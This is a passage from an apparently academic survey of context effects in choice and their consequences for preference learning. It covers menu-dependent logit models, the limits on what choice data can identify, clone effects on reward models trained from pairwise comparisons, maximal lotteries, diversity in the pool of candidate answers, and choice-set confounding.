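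The context effects persisted but reversed, so that decoys and extreme options hurt the options they normally help. The reversal was robust enough that Liu and Trueblood ran a third experiment to study it with consumer goods and gambles. They think people had learned how much each attribute mattered to them but still judged the jobs relative to one another. That fits distortion in the comparison better than it fits the idea that people know their preferences imprecisely or invent them because they have none. However, a single session of counting circles provides only modest experience, and the studies of familiar products suggest the opposite.

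### The dispute over divisive normalisation

Evidence from the brain might have strengthened the case for distortion. Neurons in sensory areas respond to a stimulus relative to the activity around them, and some neuroscientists think the brain treats value the same way, dividing each option's value by the average or total on offer. If two options are worth 10 and 8, dividing by the average of all three options leaves a gap of 0.32 between them when the third is worth 1, and 0.24 when it is worth 7. The theory therefore predicts that people will pick the best option less reliably as the third option improves.

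Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported this pattern in 2013. Sebastian Gluth and colleagues did not find it in two preregistered experiments published in 2020, one of them a direct replication. Related experiments used a third option that people could see but not choose. According to *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, the effect in earlier papers of this kind was confounded with the difference in utility between the two available options. The apparent influence of the third option could therefore have come from some choices being easier than others.

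These failures are only limited evidence against the adaptive gain model, because it works on separate attributes and predicts which of two options a decoy will favour, whereas dividing whole values by a common number can only narrow or widen the gap between them. But the failures do weaken the argument that context effects are a by-product of a well-established way the brain handles value.

### Is the undistorted value the right one?

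Even a complete model of the distortion would not settle what to do with it. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that behavioural economists tend to picture an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside an error-prone psychology, and to assume that correcting the errors would reveal what the person really wants. Their counterexample is an imaginary character, SuperReasoner, who never reasons badly but wants cake more when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter. Since there is no error to correct, this method cannot produce a single preference between cake and fruit.

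The same difficulty applies to the house example. An analyst could ignore the menu averages, add up the levels and conclude that A and B are tied, since 3 + 8 equals 8 + 3. In that experiment the correction is easy to defend, because the task was to find the best deal and people's pay depended on it. A shopper comparing cameras has no such standard. Even an analyst who could predict the shopper's choices perfectly on every menu would not know whether the menu's influence was a mistake.

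## Models with menu terms: what the data can and cannot determine

The process models in the previous section start from a theory of how people compare options. Another approach is to add terms for the menu to the logit model without such a theory and estimate those terms from people's choices. These models often predict choices better than the plain logit model. But even unlimited data cannot determine one of the quantities they contain, the utility gap between two options apart from any menu.

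### A utility for every menu

The most general version is the universal logit model, which McFadden and two colleagues described in 1977. It gives each option x a separate utility u(x | C) for every menu C:

P(x | C) = exp(u(x | C)) / Σ exp(u(y | C)), where the sum runs over every option y in C

With so much freedom, the model can fit any pattern of choices, so it predicts nothing about menus that nobody has seen. Its use is as a starting point. Richard Batsell and John Polking showed in 1985 that an analyst can break such a model into simpler parts, and later work writes each utility as

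u(x | C) = v(x) + Σ v(x | y) + Σ v(x | y, z) + …

Here v(x) is the option's intrinsic utility, v(x | y) is the effect on x of having y on the menu, and v(x | y, z) is any further effect on it of having both y and z on the menu. The sums run over the other options on the menu, and the series continues up to the term that includes all of them. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the familiar context effects in these terms. A decoy has a positive effect on its target, a near-duplicate has a negative effect on its twin, and two extremes have a positive joint effect on the option between them.

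Cutting the series off early gives simpler models. The first term alone gives the ordinary logit model. The first two give the context-dependent random utility model (CDM), which Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) proposed as a compromise in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*. In the CDM, utilities depend on the menu and regularity can fail, so despite its name it is not a random utility model in the sense used so far.

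| Number of options, n | Logit: n − 1 parameters | CDM: n(n − 1) − 1 | Universal logit: (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 4,097 |
| 20 | 19 | 379 | 9,437,185 |

Seshadri and colleagues simplify the CDM further, to

P(x | C) = exp(Σ e(x, z)) / Σ exp(Σ e(y, z))

where e(x, z) is how far z pushes x's utility up or down, and each inner sum runs over the other options on the menu. The intrinsic utilities have disappeared from the formula. They are folded into the pushes, because e(x, z) stands for v(x | z) − v(z), so an option with a high intrinsic utility becomes one that pushes all the others down. The CDM can therefore describe even a person who obeys IIA perfectly as someone whose choices consist of nothing but menu effects.

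The logit model is a special case of the CDM, so comparing their fit provides a test of IIA. In simulations with six options, Seshadri and colleagues found that this test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as intended, while a test based on the universal logit model rejected it far too often unless the dataset was large. The CDM test is more reliable because it assumes that options affect one another only in pairs. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves that any general test with a low worst-case error needs a number of choices that grows exponentially with the number of options.

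### Why menus must differ in size

Suppose someone choosing among a, b and c picks a 80 percent of the time and the others 10 percent each. Under IIA, these shares determine the choice probabilities in every pair, so a must beat b 89 percent of the time. Under the CDM, they leave the pairwise probabilities undetermined, and Seshadri and colleagues give parameters that produce the same shares but make b and c each beat a 89 percent of the time in pairs. With those parameters, the estimated gap of a over b is +2.08 on the menu of three and −2.09 in the pair.

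They prove that choices from menus of a single size, however many there are, never determine the parameters of a CDM. For example, suppose x's intrinsic utility rises by 2 and each other option on the menu lowers x's utility by an additional 1. On any menu of three, these changes cancel, so the choice probabilities stay the same. In a pair, x's utility would be 1 higher, but an analyst who sees only menus of three can't detect this.

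A dataset of pairs has the same problem. In a pair, the log-odds of x over y equal e(x, y) − e(y, x). Adding z would change them by e(x, z) − e(y, z), but choices from pairs do not identify either of those terms, so they cannot determine the effect of a third option. Pairs can still show that the logit model is wrong, as they did when the gaps between the three gambles of Mellers and colleagues failed to add up.

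Two menu sizes are enough if the data cover every menu of both sizes and at least one size is larger than two but smaller than the full set. For ten options, that could mean all 45 pairs and all 120 menus of three. Estimating the universal logit model would require all 1,013 menus of two or more. With only three options, the three pairs and the full menu are also enough, since they give five independent log-odds for five parameters.

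Software will return an answer even when the data don't determine one, because analysts usually add a penalty that favours small parameters. When the data are all pairs, the usual penalty sets e(x, z) to half the log-odds of x over z. Seshadri and colleagues call this quite possibly the best outcome one could hope for from pairs, but it produces a context effect even for a person who follows the logit model exactly and so has none. If that person's gap between x and y is 0.4, the fitted CDM reproduces the 0.4 in a pair but predicts 0.6 on every menu of three and 0.8 on every menu of four. A developer who fitted a CDM to ordinary reward-model data would face the same problem, because those data are nearly all pairs.

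### How well the models predict

DeepHalo is a neural network built on the same expansion. Each additional layer lets it represent joint effects of more options, so an analyst can limit how many options act together by limiting the number of layers. DeepHalo can also use the options' features, such as price or travel time.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on hotel bookings and on two sets of travel choices from the San Francisco area that Seshadri and colleagues had also used. The table shows their results, converted to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, on data held back from training. The middle column is for a model equivalent to the full CDM.

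| Choices | Logit | Single-option effects only | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Travel to shops | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Travel to work | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

Most of the improvement in the travel data comes from letting each option individually affect the others. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to effects of one or two other options fitted almost exactly as well as one with no limit. With features included, DeepHalo also predicted best among nine models on 81,086 trips in London and 275,609 hotel bookings on Expedia.

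Some of these gains may not reflect context effects, because which options a traveller or hotel guest sees can depend on who they are, a problem discussed later. Even where the menu effects are real, better predictions don't show that a model has found the right intrinsic utilities. In one of Seshadri and colleagues' tests, people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The CDM predicted held-out choices better than the logit and mixed logit models. But every menu had three photographs, so by the paper's theorem the choices could not have determined the CDM's parameters. Infinitely many sets of parameters would have fitted the training data equally well, and the penalty determined which one resulted.

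### Nobody reveals a preference on a menu of one

Varying the menus solves the problem with the photographs, but a deeper problem remains even with unlimited choices from every possible menu.

Zhang and colleagues work out what such data could determine. They call it the relative context effect. For options x and y and a set T of other options, it is

α(x, y; T) = [v(x | T) + v(x | T, y)] − [v(y | T) + v(y | T, x)]

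If T is empty, this becomes

α(x, y) = [v(x) + v(x | y)] − [v(y) + v(y | x)]

which is the log-odds of x over y in a pair. If T contains one option, α is the change in those log-odds when that option joins the pair. Larger sets give any further change that their smaller subsets don't account for. The data therefore determine the gap in a pair and every movement away from it. They never determine v(x) − v(y) by itself, because the intrinsic utilities always appear together with the effects the two options have on each other.

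Suppose someone's log-odds of choosing tea over coffee are 0.4. Tea's intrinsic utility may be 0.4 higher than coffee's, with no menu effect. The two could also have equal intrinsic utilities, with tea's presence on the menu lowering the utility of every other option by 0.4. Both accounts predict the same choices on every menu because a person can choose tea only when it is on the menu.

The same adjustment works for any option x in any model of this kind. Adding an amount t to x's intrinsic utility and to its effect on every other option raises all utilities by t on menus with x and changes nothing on menus without it, so the choice probabilities stay the same. To tell the two versions apart, an analyst would need to observe x's utility when x is the only option, but people then choose x with certainty, which reveals nothing about its utility.

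A convention therefore has to settle the intrinsic gap. In the original expansion used by Seshadri and colleagues, the effects of each option on all the others must add up to zero, as must the intrinsic utilities. That makes an option's intrinsic utility equal to minus its average push on the others. A different convention follows from Zhang and colleagues' remark that the universal logit model can fit any data if each utility is simply the logarithm of a choice probability. On a menu of one, that probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so every intrinsic utility is 0. Applied to the earlier example with a, b and c, in which b and c each beat a in a pair, these conventions and two others give:

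| Convention | Intrinsic gap, a over b |
|---|---|
| Each option's effects on the others add up to zero | −4.18 |
| Utility is the logarithm of the choice probability | 0 |
| The gap in a pair is the intrinsic gap | −2.09 |
| The gap on the full menu is the intrinsic gap | +2.08 |

All four reproduce the same choice probabilities on every menu. The first gives a gap twice as large as any in the data. That gap also depends on which options are in the dataset. If the researcher adds a fourth option, the averages change, and the intrinsic gap between a and b can change too, even if people choose from the old menus exactly as before.

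Pairs cannot always be treated as free of context effects. Zhang and colleagues use an invented set of market shares in which Pepsi beats Coke by 98 to 2, while each of them ties with 7-Up. With all three on offer, the shares are 49 percent for Pepsi, 1 for Coke and 50 for 7-Up. Adding Pepsi moves the gap of Coke over 7-Up from 0 to −3.91, and the relative context effect measures this correctly. But Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the result for Pepsi and Coke that people inherently prefer Pepsi, which doesn't follow. If gaps in pairs were intrinsic, two drinks that both tie with 7-Up would have to tie with each other. The gap of 3.89 between the colas must therefore include some effect of seeing them together.

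### What features can settle

One way to reduce the freedom is to assume that menu effects work through the options' features. In the linear context logit of Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, the weight people put on each feature depends on the average features of the menu:

weights on menu C = θ + A × (average features of C)

An option's utility is the weighted sum of its features. θ holds the base weights, and A is a table showing how the menu's average on one feature changes the weight on another. With d features there are d² + d parameters however many options exist, and the model can make predictions about options that are not in the data. The data determine all the parameters if the menus differ enough in their averages and contain enough different options. For instance, d + 1 suitably varied menus, each with d + 1 suitably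 varied options, are enough.

The data determine θ, which gives each option a base utility, but θ depends on where the analyst puts the zero point of each feature. Tomlinson and Benson illustrate their model with restaurants scored on price, speed and wine selection, with zero as the average. The base weights are −1, 1 and 1, respectively. When the average price on the menu rises by one unit, the weight on speed falls by 1 and the weight on wine selection rises by 1.

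A burger restaurant scores −1, 2 and −1, and a steakhouse scores 1, 0 and 1. With the base weights, the burger restaurant leads by 2. If the analyst instead measures price from the steakhouse's level, the base weights must become −1, 0 and 2 to keep every prediction the same, and the steakhouse leads by 2. The base gap is the gap on a menu whose average features are zero, so moving the zero point means choosing a different reference menu. Tomlinson and Benson centre each feature on its average in the dataset, which is reasonable, but a dataset with more expensive restaurants would give a different base gap for the same two restaurants.

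*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) makes a stronger assumption, that people have one underlying ranking based on all the features but compare two options using only the features that stand out for that pair. Their choices can then form cycles even though they have a single ranking. Under a stated condition, pairwise comparisons alone determine the model's parameters and therefore the ranking. The analyst has to assume which features stand out and that a feature people overlooked should have counted. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) likewise recovers a preference from menus of two and three options by assuming a particular structure for how people choose. It cautions against inferring welfare directly from choice frequencies, for example by assuming that an option people rarely choose from any menu must be the worst.

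### What other kinds of data can settle

Another possibility is to add the same option to every menu and measure the others against it. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) does this for reward models by letting annotators reject all the responses. A response's score is then how far it is above or below the annotator's threshold for rejecting everything, so a score of zero marks that threshold. This shows a developer whether the best response is good enough, which ordinary comparisons don't show. However, the model assumes the standard logit form, so a decoy that changed how annotators saw the other responses would still distort the scores. The threshold also varies between prompts.

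Ratings come closest to a menu of one, since a person can rate an option without seeing any other. They require people to use the scale consistently, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. Ratings may also disagree with choices, and the analyst still has to decide which to believe. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) checks whether ratings of two AI responses imply the same winner as a direct comparison of them, and treats the mismatches as a problem for training.

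Asking people what they would pay for an improvement also supplies a unit. Annotators in Whitfill and Slocum's study reported that this took about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain choices. The amounts can be interpreted as utility only if a dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which makes the scales comparable but removes any real difference in how strongly people care overall. Each payment is for moving from one response to another, so people still judge the two side by side.

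Economists have traditionally used lotteries to measure preference strength. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. If the person maximises expected utility, the utility of B is seven-tenths of the way from that of C to that of A. This gives the ratio of two utility gaps without relying on how inconsistently the person chooses.

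But the experiment with supermarket receipts showed that people's choices about gambles depend on the other amounts they have seen. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, review four experiments that offered people 50–50 chances to win or lose money. The same gambles appeared in sets with different ranges of gains and losses. People accepted these shared gambles much more often when the other gains in the set were small and the other losses large than when the other gains were large and the other losses small.

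Walasek and colleagues also estimated loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, from random halves of a large set of choices between gambles. A person's rank in loss aversion on one half was unrelated to their rank on the other, and random choice alone did not explain this. They conclude that estimating loss aversion from such choices is futile. Other quantities may be easier to recover, since loss aversion is known to be among the least reliable parameters in its theory. Still, anyone who uses lotteries to avoid the influence of one menu has to show that the result doesn't depend on the set of lotteries.

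### Why the simplest account may not be the true one

With tea and coffee, most analysts would pick the account in which tea has an intrinsic lead of 0.4 and the menu has no effect, because it is simpler and fits every choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a more general problem, in which an observer tries to split an agent's behaviour into what it wants and how it decides. They prove that no unique split exists, and that observing the agent in more environments doesn't help. They also show that a reasonable preference for simplicity cannot separate the true split from others that would lead to very bad decisions on the agent's behalf. The observer needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and cannot get it from observations alone.

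Predictive accuracy is not a reliable guide to whether a menu effect exists. In a survey that Tomlinson and Benson analysed, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi drawn at random from a hundred. People who saw oilier selections were more averse to oily sushi, and because the selections were random, the menu itself probably caused this. Yet adding menu terms to the logit model did not improve predictions of people's favourites in held-out data.

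## Which answers enter the dataset: cloned descriptions of Paris

In most of the cases so far, the person choosing saw the extra option alongside the others. Annotators whose choices train a reward model usually see only two answers at a time, so a third answer can't influence them. But a third answer can still change the estimated gap between the two, because the developer fits one set of scores to all the comparisons.

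### One score for people who disagree

If all annotators share one Bradley–Terry model, the true utilities give the right choice probability for every pair. With enough comparisons the developer recovers them, whichever answers happen to be in the dataset (the pool). If annotators differ, there is usually no set of scores that fits every pair. The fitted scores r then meet a weaker condition. Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often, and ignore the small penalty on large scores that developers usually add. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for every answer x,

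average of P(x beats y) = average of 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(x) − r(y))])

where both averages run over the other answers y in the pool. The left side is x's average win rate. The fit reproduces these averages, though it can be wrong about any particular pair. Since the right side rises with r(x), answers with higher average win rates get higher scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for annotators with differing preferences and pointed out that the average win rate is a rescaled Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate they rank lower. They also show that if people always choose what they prefer, an answer's average win rate is the share of the pool that a person likes less, averaged over people. The strength of someone's preference for A over B therefore affects the gap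 between the two win rates only through the number of pool answers they rank between A and B.

One of their examples is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from richer families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, while a poorer minority badly needs to know about it. Suppose the split is 80 to 20. With one answer that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, the answer without it wins 80 percent of the time. Suppose the dataset also includes four vague answers about financial aid, which the poorer students rank between the original two and the richer students rank last. The answer with the grant now wins 84 percent of its comparisons on average and the answer without it still wins 80 percent, so the grant answer gets the higher score even though no user's preference between the two has changed.

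Only some kinds of disagreement make the ranking depend on the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, given a mild condition on the distribution. The problem arises when people disagree about kinds of answer, such as topics or values. To help developers detect disagreement, they also built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. Differences between answers accounted for 89 and 77 percent of the variation in scores when they trained the model on one half at a time, but only 53 percent when they trained it on both.

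### Food, art, romance and restaurants

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) tested the effect of the answer pool using responses to the request "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions that each focused on food, art or romance. It also simulated the annotators, following instructions about how much they cared for each topic.

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
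|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The first dataset had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions on these three topics. The second was the same size but included a fourth topic, restaurants, which is nearly a copy of food. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset. Romance had the highest average score under the first model, and art had the highest under the second.

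Average win rates predict the switch. If annotators always choose the topic they like more, romance beats art 70 percent of the time, art beats food 70 percent of the time, and food beats romance 60 percent of the time. Treating restaurants as an exact copy of food gives:

| Topics in the pool | Romance | Art | Food | Fitted gap, romance over art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, art | 70% | 30% | – | 0.85 |
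| Romance, art, food | 55% | 50% | 45% | 0.13 |
| Romance, art, food, restaurants | 50% | 57% | 47% | −0.20 |

Art does well against food and romance does badly, so each additional food description shifts the gap in art's favor. As the share of food descriptions in the pool neared 100 percent, the gap would approach −1.25. In every row, 70 percent of annotators prefer romance to art.

The experiment shows that clones can reverse a learned ranking, but its setting was designed to make this effect visible. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how common clones are in practice. They add that answers to a simple request to describe Paris may be more balanced than descriptions written on an assigned topic, and that the effect depends on what the annotators want. Real annotators might also be less neatly divided than the simulated ones.

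### Weighting answers by the space around them

Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding an answer within ε of an existing one gives the two scores within δ of each other and moves no existing score by more than δ. The distance is typically between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents texts. The definition assumes that the observed win rates match those of the whole population, because in a small dataset even a clone can add new information. This definition is stricter than the corresponding condition on voting rules, which concerns only who wins.

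The standard method fails this test even with an exact copy. The proof uses three groups of people with the same circular pattern of tastes as the Paris annotators. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that paraphrases are common because a language model tends to produce a few main kinds of answer to a given prompt, each in many wordings. The number of wordings of each kind in the pool depends as much on how the developer samples and filters them as on what anyone prefers.

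The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose gives each answer a weight, equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. The fit then multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers. As a result, scores follow a weighted average win rate,

sum over y of w(y) × P(x beats y)

in which a crowd of similar answers counts for little more than one.

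They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Three answers sit at its corners, and a fourth then appears close to one of those answers.

| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the clone | – | 0.395 |

The clone takes most of its neighbour's weight because it lies between that corner and the rest of the square. The pair's total weight determines how much is left for the other answers, and it rises only from 0.375 to 0.420. With equal weights, it would have risen from a third to a half. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same score on both datasets, and romance scored highest on both.

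The guarantee requires people's utilities to change gradually with the distance between answers. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" might violate this, because they may have similar embeddings but very different consequences. The weights also depend on what counts as the space of possible answers. Procaccia and colleagues first used a 1,500-dimensional cube, then a narrower region, because much of the cube may not correspond to any answer a person would accept. Romance ranked first both times, but Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee always depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space.

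Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted fit approximates the standard fit to a pool containing every possible answer, spread evenly over the space. The gap between two answers is therefore still relative to a pool. The developer has improved on the accidental pool by choosing one deliberately, but a different embedding would imply a different pool and possibly a different gap.

Even with an agreed pool, the gap would not equal people's average strength of preference. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with two populations that each choose B over A two-thirds of the time. In the first, B is 0.69 ahead for everyone. In one version of the second, B is 6.91 ahead for half the people and A is 0.69 ahead for the rest, so the average gap is 3.11. Other versions make the average as large as one likes without changing how often people choose B. A developer who assumes a single Bradley–Terry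 model would report 0.69 for both populations.

### Maximal lotteries

Another response is to stop computing scores. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, using an example about favourite colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green.

In comparisons between only red and blue, blue wins 60 percent of the time. When green is added, red still wins two of its five comparisons with blue, but it wins all five with green because everyone prefers red to green. Red's average win rate is therefore 7/10. Blue wins three of five against each rival, for 6/10, and green wins 2/10. Red's fitted score minus blue's rises from −0.41 to +0.31. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a small language model on 2,048 simulated comparisons of each kind. It nearly always answered blue when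 the data had only red and blue, and red when the data also included green. Each simulated person's ranking stays fixed, so the reversal comes entirely from how the method combines the rankings.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over answers. Answers drawn from it win at least half the time, on average, against any single answer and against answers drawn from any other distribution. If one answer beats each of the others by a majority, the lottery always picks it, so here it picks blue with or without green. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery mixes answers. A family of methods called Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery by training a model to produce answers that people would choose over those of a rival model, often a version of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used such a method to train a model that answered blue on both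 datasets. When three people's rankings formed a perfect cycle, the method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one colour arbitrarily.

For the Paris topics, the maximal lottery is 40 percent romance, 20 percent art and 40 percent food. An exact copy of food would share food's 40 percent and leave the other topics' percentages unchanged. But Halpern and colleagues point out that approximate clones can change the lottery, however close they are. If 51 percent of people preferred restaurants to food and the two were otherwise interchangeable, restaurants would get the whole 40 percent and food would get nothing. The lottery also depends on which other topics are in the pool. If only romance and art were available, it would always pick romance.

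The lottery doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another. It picks blue with certainty whether 51 or 99 percent of people prefer blue, so a developer can't use it to weigh the gain from answering blue against a downside or against a gain on another prompt. Even when the lottery mixes answers, the probabilities don't measure preference strength. If the share of annotators who prefer romance to art rose from 70 to 90 percent, romance's probability would fall from 40 to 29 percent and food's would rise from 40 to 57 percent, because food beats romance.

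Losing the scores need not make people worse off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average utility each method achieves in the worst case with the best achievable average. It assumes that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, where β sets how reliably choices follow utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best average, which is a fifth when β is 10. Maximal lotteries achieve that guarantee however the pairs are sampled. Standard training does worse, and its share of the best average can be arbitrarily small if developers sample the two answers in a pair together instead of independently. These are worst cases, so they don't show which method would do better on ordinary data.

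Gölz and colleagues apply the point about pools to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes of users with very different tastes and tasks. A chatbot's rating is in effect a Borda score, so it depends partly on which other chatbots it was compared with.

### Answers that models rarely give

A pool of answers can contain too many clones of one kind and can also lack other kinds entirely. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers written to express different values. The answers varied in whether they were secular or traditional, and in whether they emphasised self-expression or economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the same prompts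 to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of the people surveyed.

Developers usually generate candidates independently, so these leanings carry over to the pool. On average across the models, only 15 percent of four-answer sets contained a traditional answer and 30 percent contained one that emphasised security. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

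This made a large difference to what training could achieve. The researchers tried to steer models toward each of the four kinds of values, using three sets of candidates for the same prompts. When the candidates were generated independently, whether by one model or by 21, the fine-tuned models expressed the intended values more than the originals did only about half the time, close to chance. When one model wrote deliberately diverse candidates, the figure rose to around 70 to 90 percent. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and also judged the results. It agreed with human labels on 86 percent of secular–traditional comparisons and 78 percent of the others. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn a preference from a given pool, but does not measure how strongly any person holds it.

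Area weights would not solve this problem. If a pool has no traditional answers, the weighted method assigns the part of the space they would have occupied to the nearest answers in the pool, which may be secular.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the diverse sampling to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can observe disagreement on those prompts instead of inferring it. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark made from Reddit comments, also uses filters to diversify its options. It removes near-duplicates, rejects any option whose similarity to another is 0.8 or more, and draws on comments of differing popularity and emotional tone. These rules improve coverage, but they also determine which answers people compare. A looser similarity threshold would admit more variants of common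 answers and could change the estimated gaps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore treats the sampling scheme as part of the rule that combines people's preferences, along with the choice model and the measure of fit.

The pool can also change during training. Developers often collect new comparisons between answers from the latest version of the model, which produces more of whatever scored well before. An answer that used to face weak rivals now faces strong ones, so its average win rate falls even if nobody likes it less. If all annotators shared one Bradley–Terry model, the fit would correct for the stronger rivals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes putting valid margins of error on rewards as a largely open problem when developers choose comparisons adaptively and annotators differ.

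## Menus that depend on the person: hotels, commuters and unseen options

In most experiments on decoys and extreme options, researchers decided who saw which menu. Elsewhere, the menu often depends on the person. A travel site shows families different hotels from the ones it shows business travellers, and someone without a car can't drive to work. An analyst who compares choices across such menus is also comparing different people, and may find a context effect that doesn't exist. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) named this problem in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*. The analyst can also be wrong about which options a person noticed or could have chosen. Both errors can change the estimated gap even when no option affects how anyone values another.

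### Cats, dogs and fish

Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate confounding with people choosing a pet. A quarter of them are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25 percent of the time. The rest are dog people, who pick the dog 75 percent of the time. Nobody wants a fish, and seeing one on the menu changes nobody's choice. But three-quarters of dog people see a menu with a fish, compared with a quarter of cat people. For 160 people, that gives:

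| Menu | Cat people | Dog people | Share choosing a dog | Estimated gap, dog over cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 30 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 10 | 90 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Either menu, if everyone saw it | 40 | 120 | 62.5% | 0.51 |

An analyst who knows only the menus and the choices would conclude that fish make dogs more attractive. The dog's share rises from 1/2 to 7/10 when fish are on the menu, which violates regularity, but the true average is 5/8 on both menus. If either menus or tastes were the same for everyone, the share on each menu would be correct.

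Tomlinson and colleagues prove that menus assigned in this way can produce any pattern of choices, even if every person follows the logit model exactly. Each menu can have its own type of person, who sees only that menu and whose utilities produce the observed shares on it. A population of these types reproduces the whole dataset. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, proves a similar result for people who each have a fixed ranking and always follow it. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a violation of IIA or regularity that menus affect people's choices without knowing something about who saw which menu.

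### Weighting and controls

If the analyst knows who the cat people are, there are two standard corrections. One of them, inverse probability weighting, divides each choice by the probability that the person would see that menu. Dog people have a 1/4 chance of seeing the menu of two and cat people have a 3/4 chance, so each dog person's choice from it counts 4 times and each cat person's counts 4/3 times. The 30 dog people then count as 120 and the 30 cat people as 40, which restores the original mix, and the dog's share becomes 5/8. The same calculation gives 5/8 on the menu of three.

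Weighting works only if every kind of person has some chance of seeing every menu, a condition called positivity. The recorded traits must also capture everything about a person that affects which menu they see. This second condition is plausible when a recommender system picks the menu and the analyst has the same information as the system, but less so when people assemble their own menus by clicking around an online shop.

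Regression controls instead add the traits to the utility formula, so that the dog's estimated lead over the cat can differ between the two groups. In the pet example, this lead is −1.10 for cat people and +1.10 for dog people, with or without the fish. These separate estimates are more informative than the single figure of 0.51 that weighting gives for the population. But the method requires the recorded traits to account for all the differences in people's tastes, and the formula to have the right form. An analyst can also combine the two methods, which works if the conditions for either one hold, though the estimates are noisier.

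Good predictions don't show that a model has avoided the problem. Tomlinson and colleagues simulated people choosing from menus that were matched to their tastes to varying degrees. As the match grew stronger, models that ignored people's traits got better at predicting new choices from matched menus but worse at predicting choices from random menus.

### Commuters and hotels

The San Francisco travel data had been a common test for models with menu effects, including the CDM, in which each option can raise or lower the utility of the others. Of 1,661 commuters who could drive alone, share a car or take transit, 72 percent drove alone. Of 829 who could also cycle, 83 percent drove alone. It is hard to see why being able to cycle would make people more likely to drive.

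The way the menus were built is a more likely explanation. The survey's compilers inferred each person's options from their answers. For example, they counted walking as an option if the trip was under four miles, and driving if the person had a licence and the household had a car. People with different menus therefore also differed in their circumstances. Tomlinson and colleagues tested whether menu terms still improved the fit once the model included people's traits. The table shows the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the choices.

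| Choices | Gain from menu terms, traits ignored | Gain from menu terms, traits included |
|---|---|---|
| Travel to work | 85 | 20 |
| Travel to shops | 96 | 29 |
| Expedia hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 |

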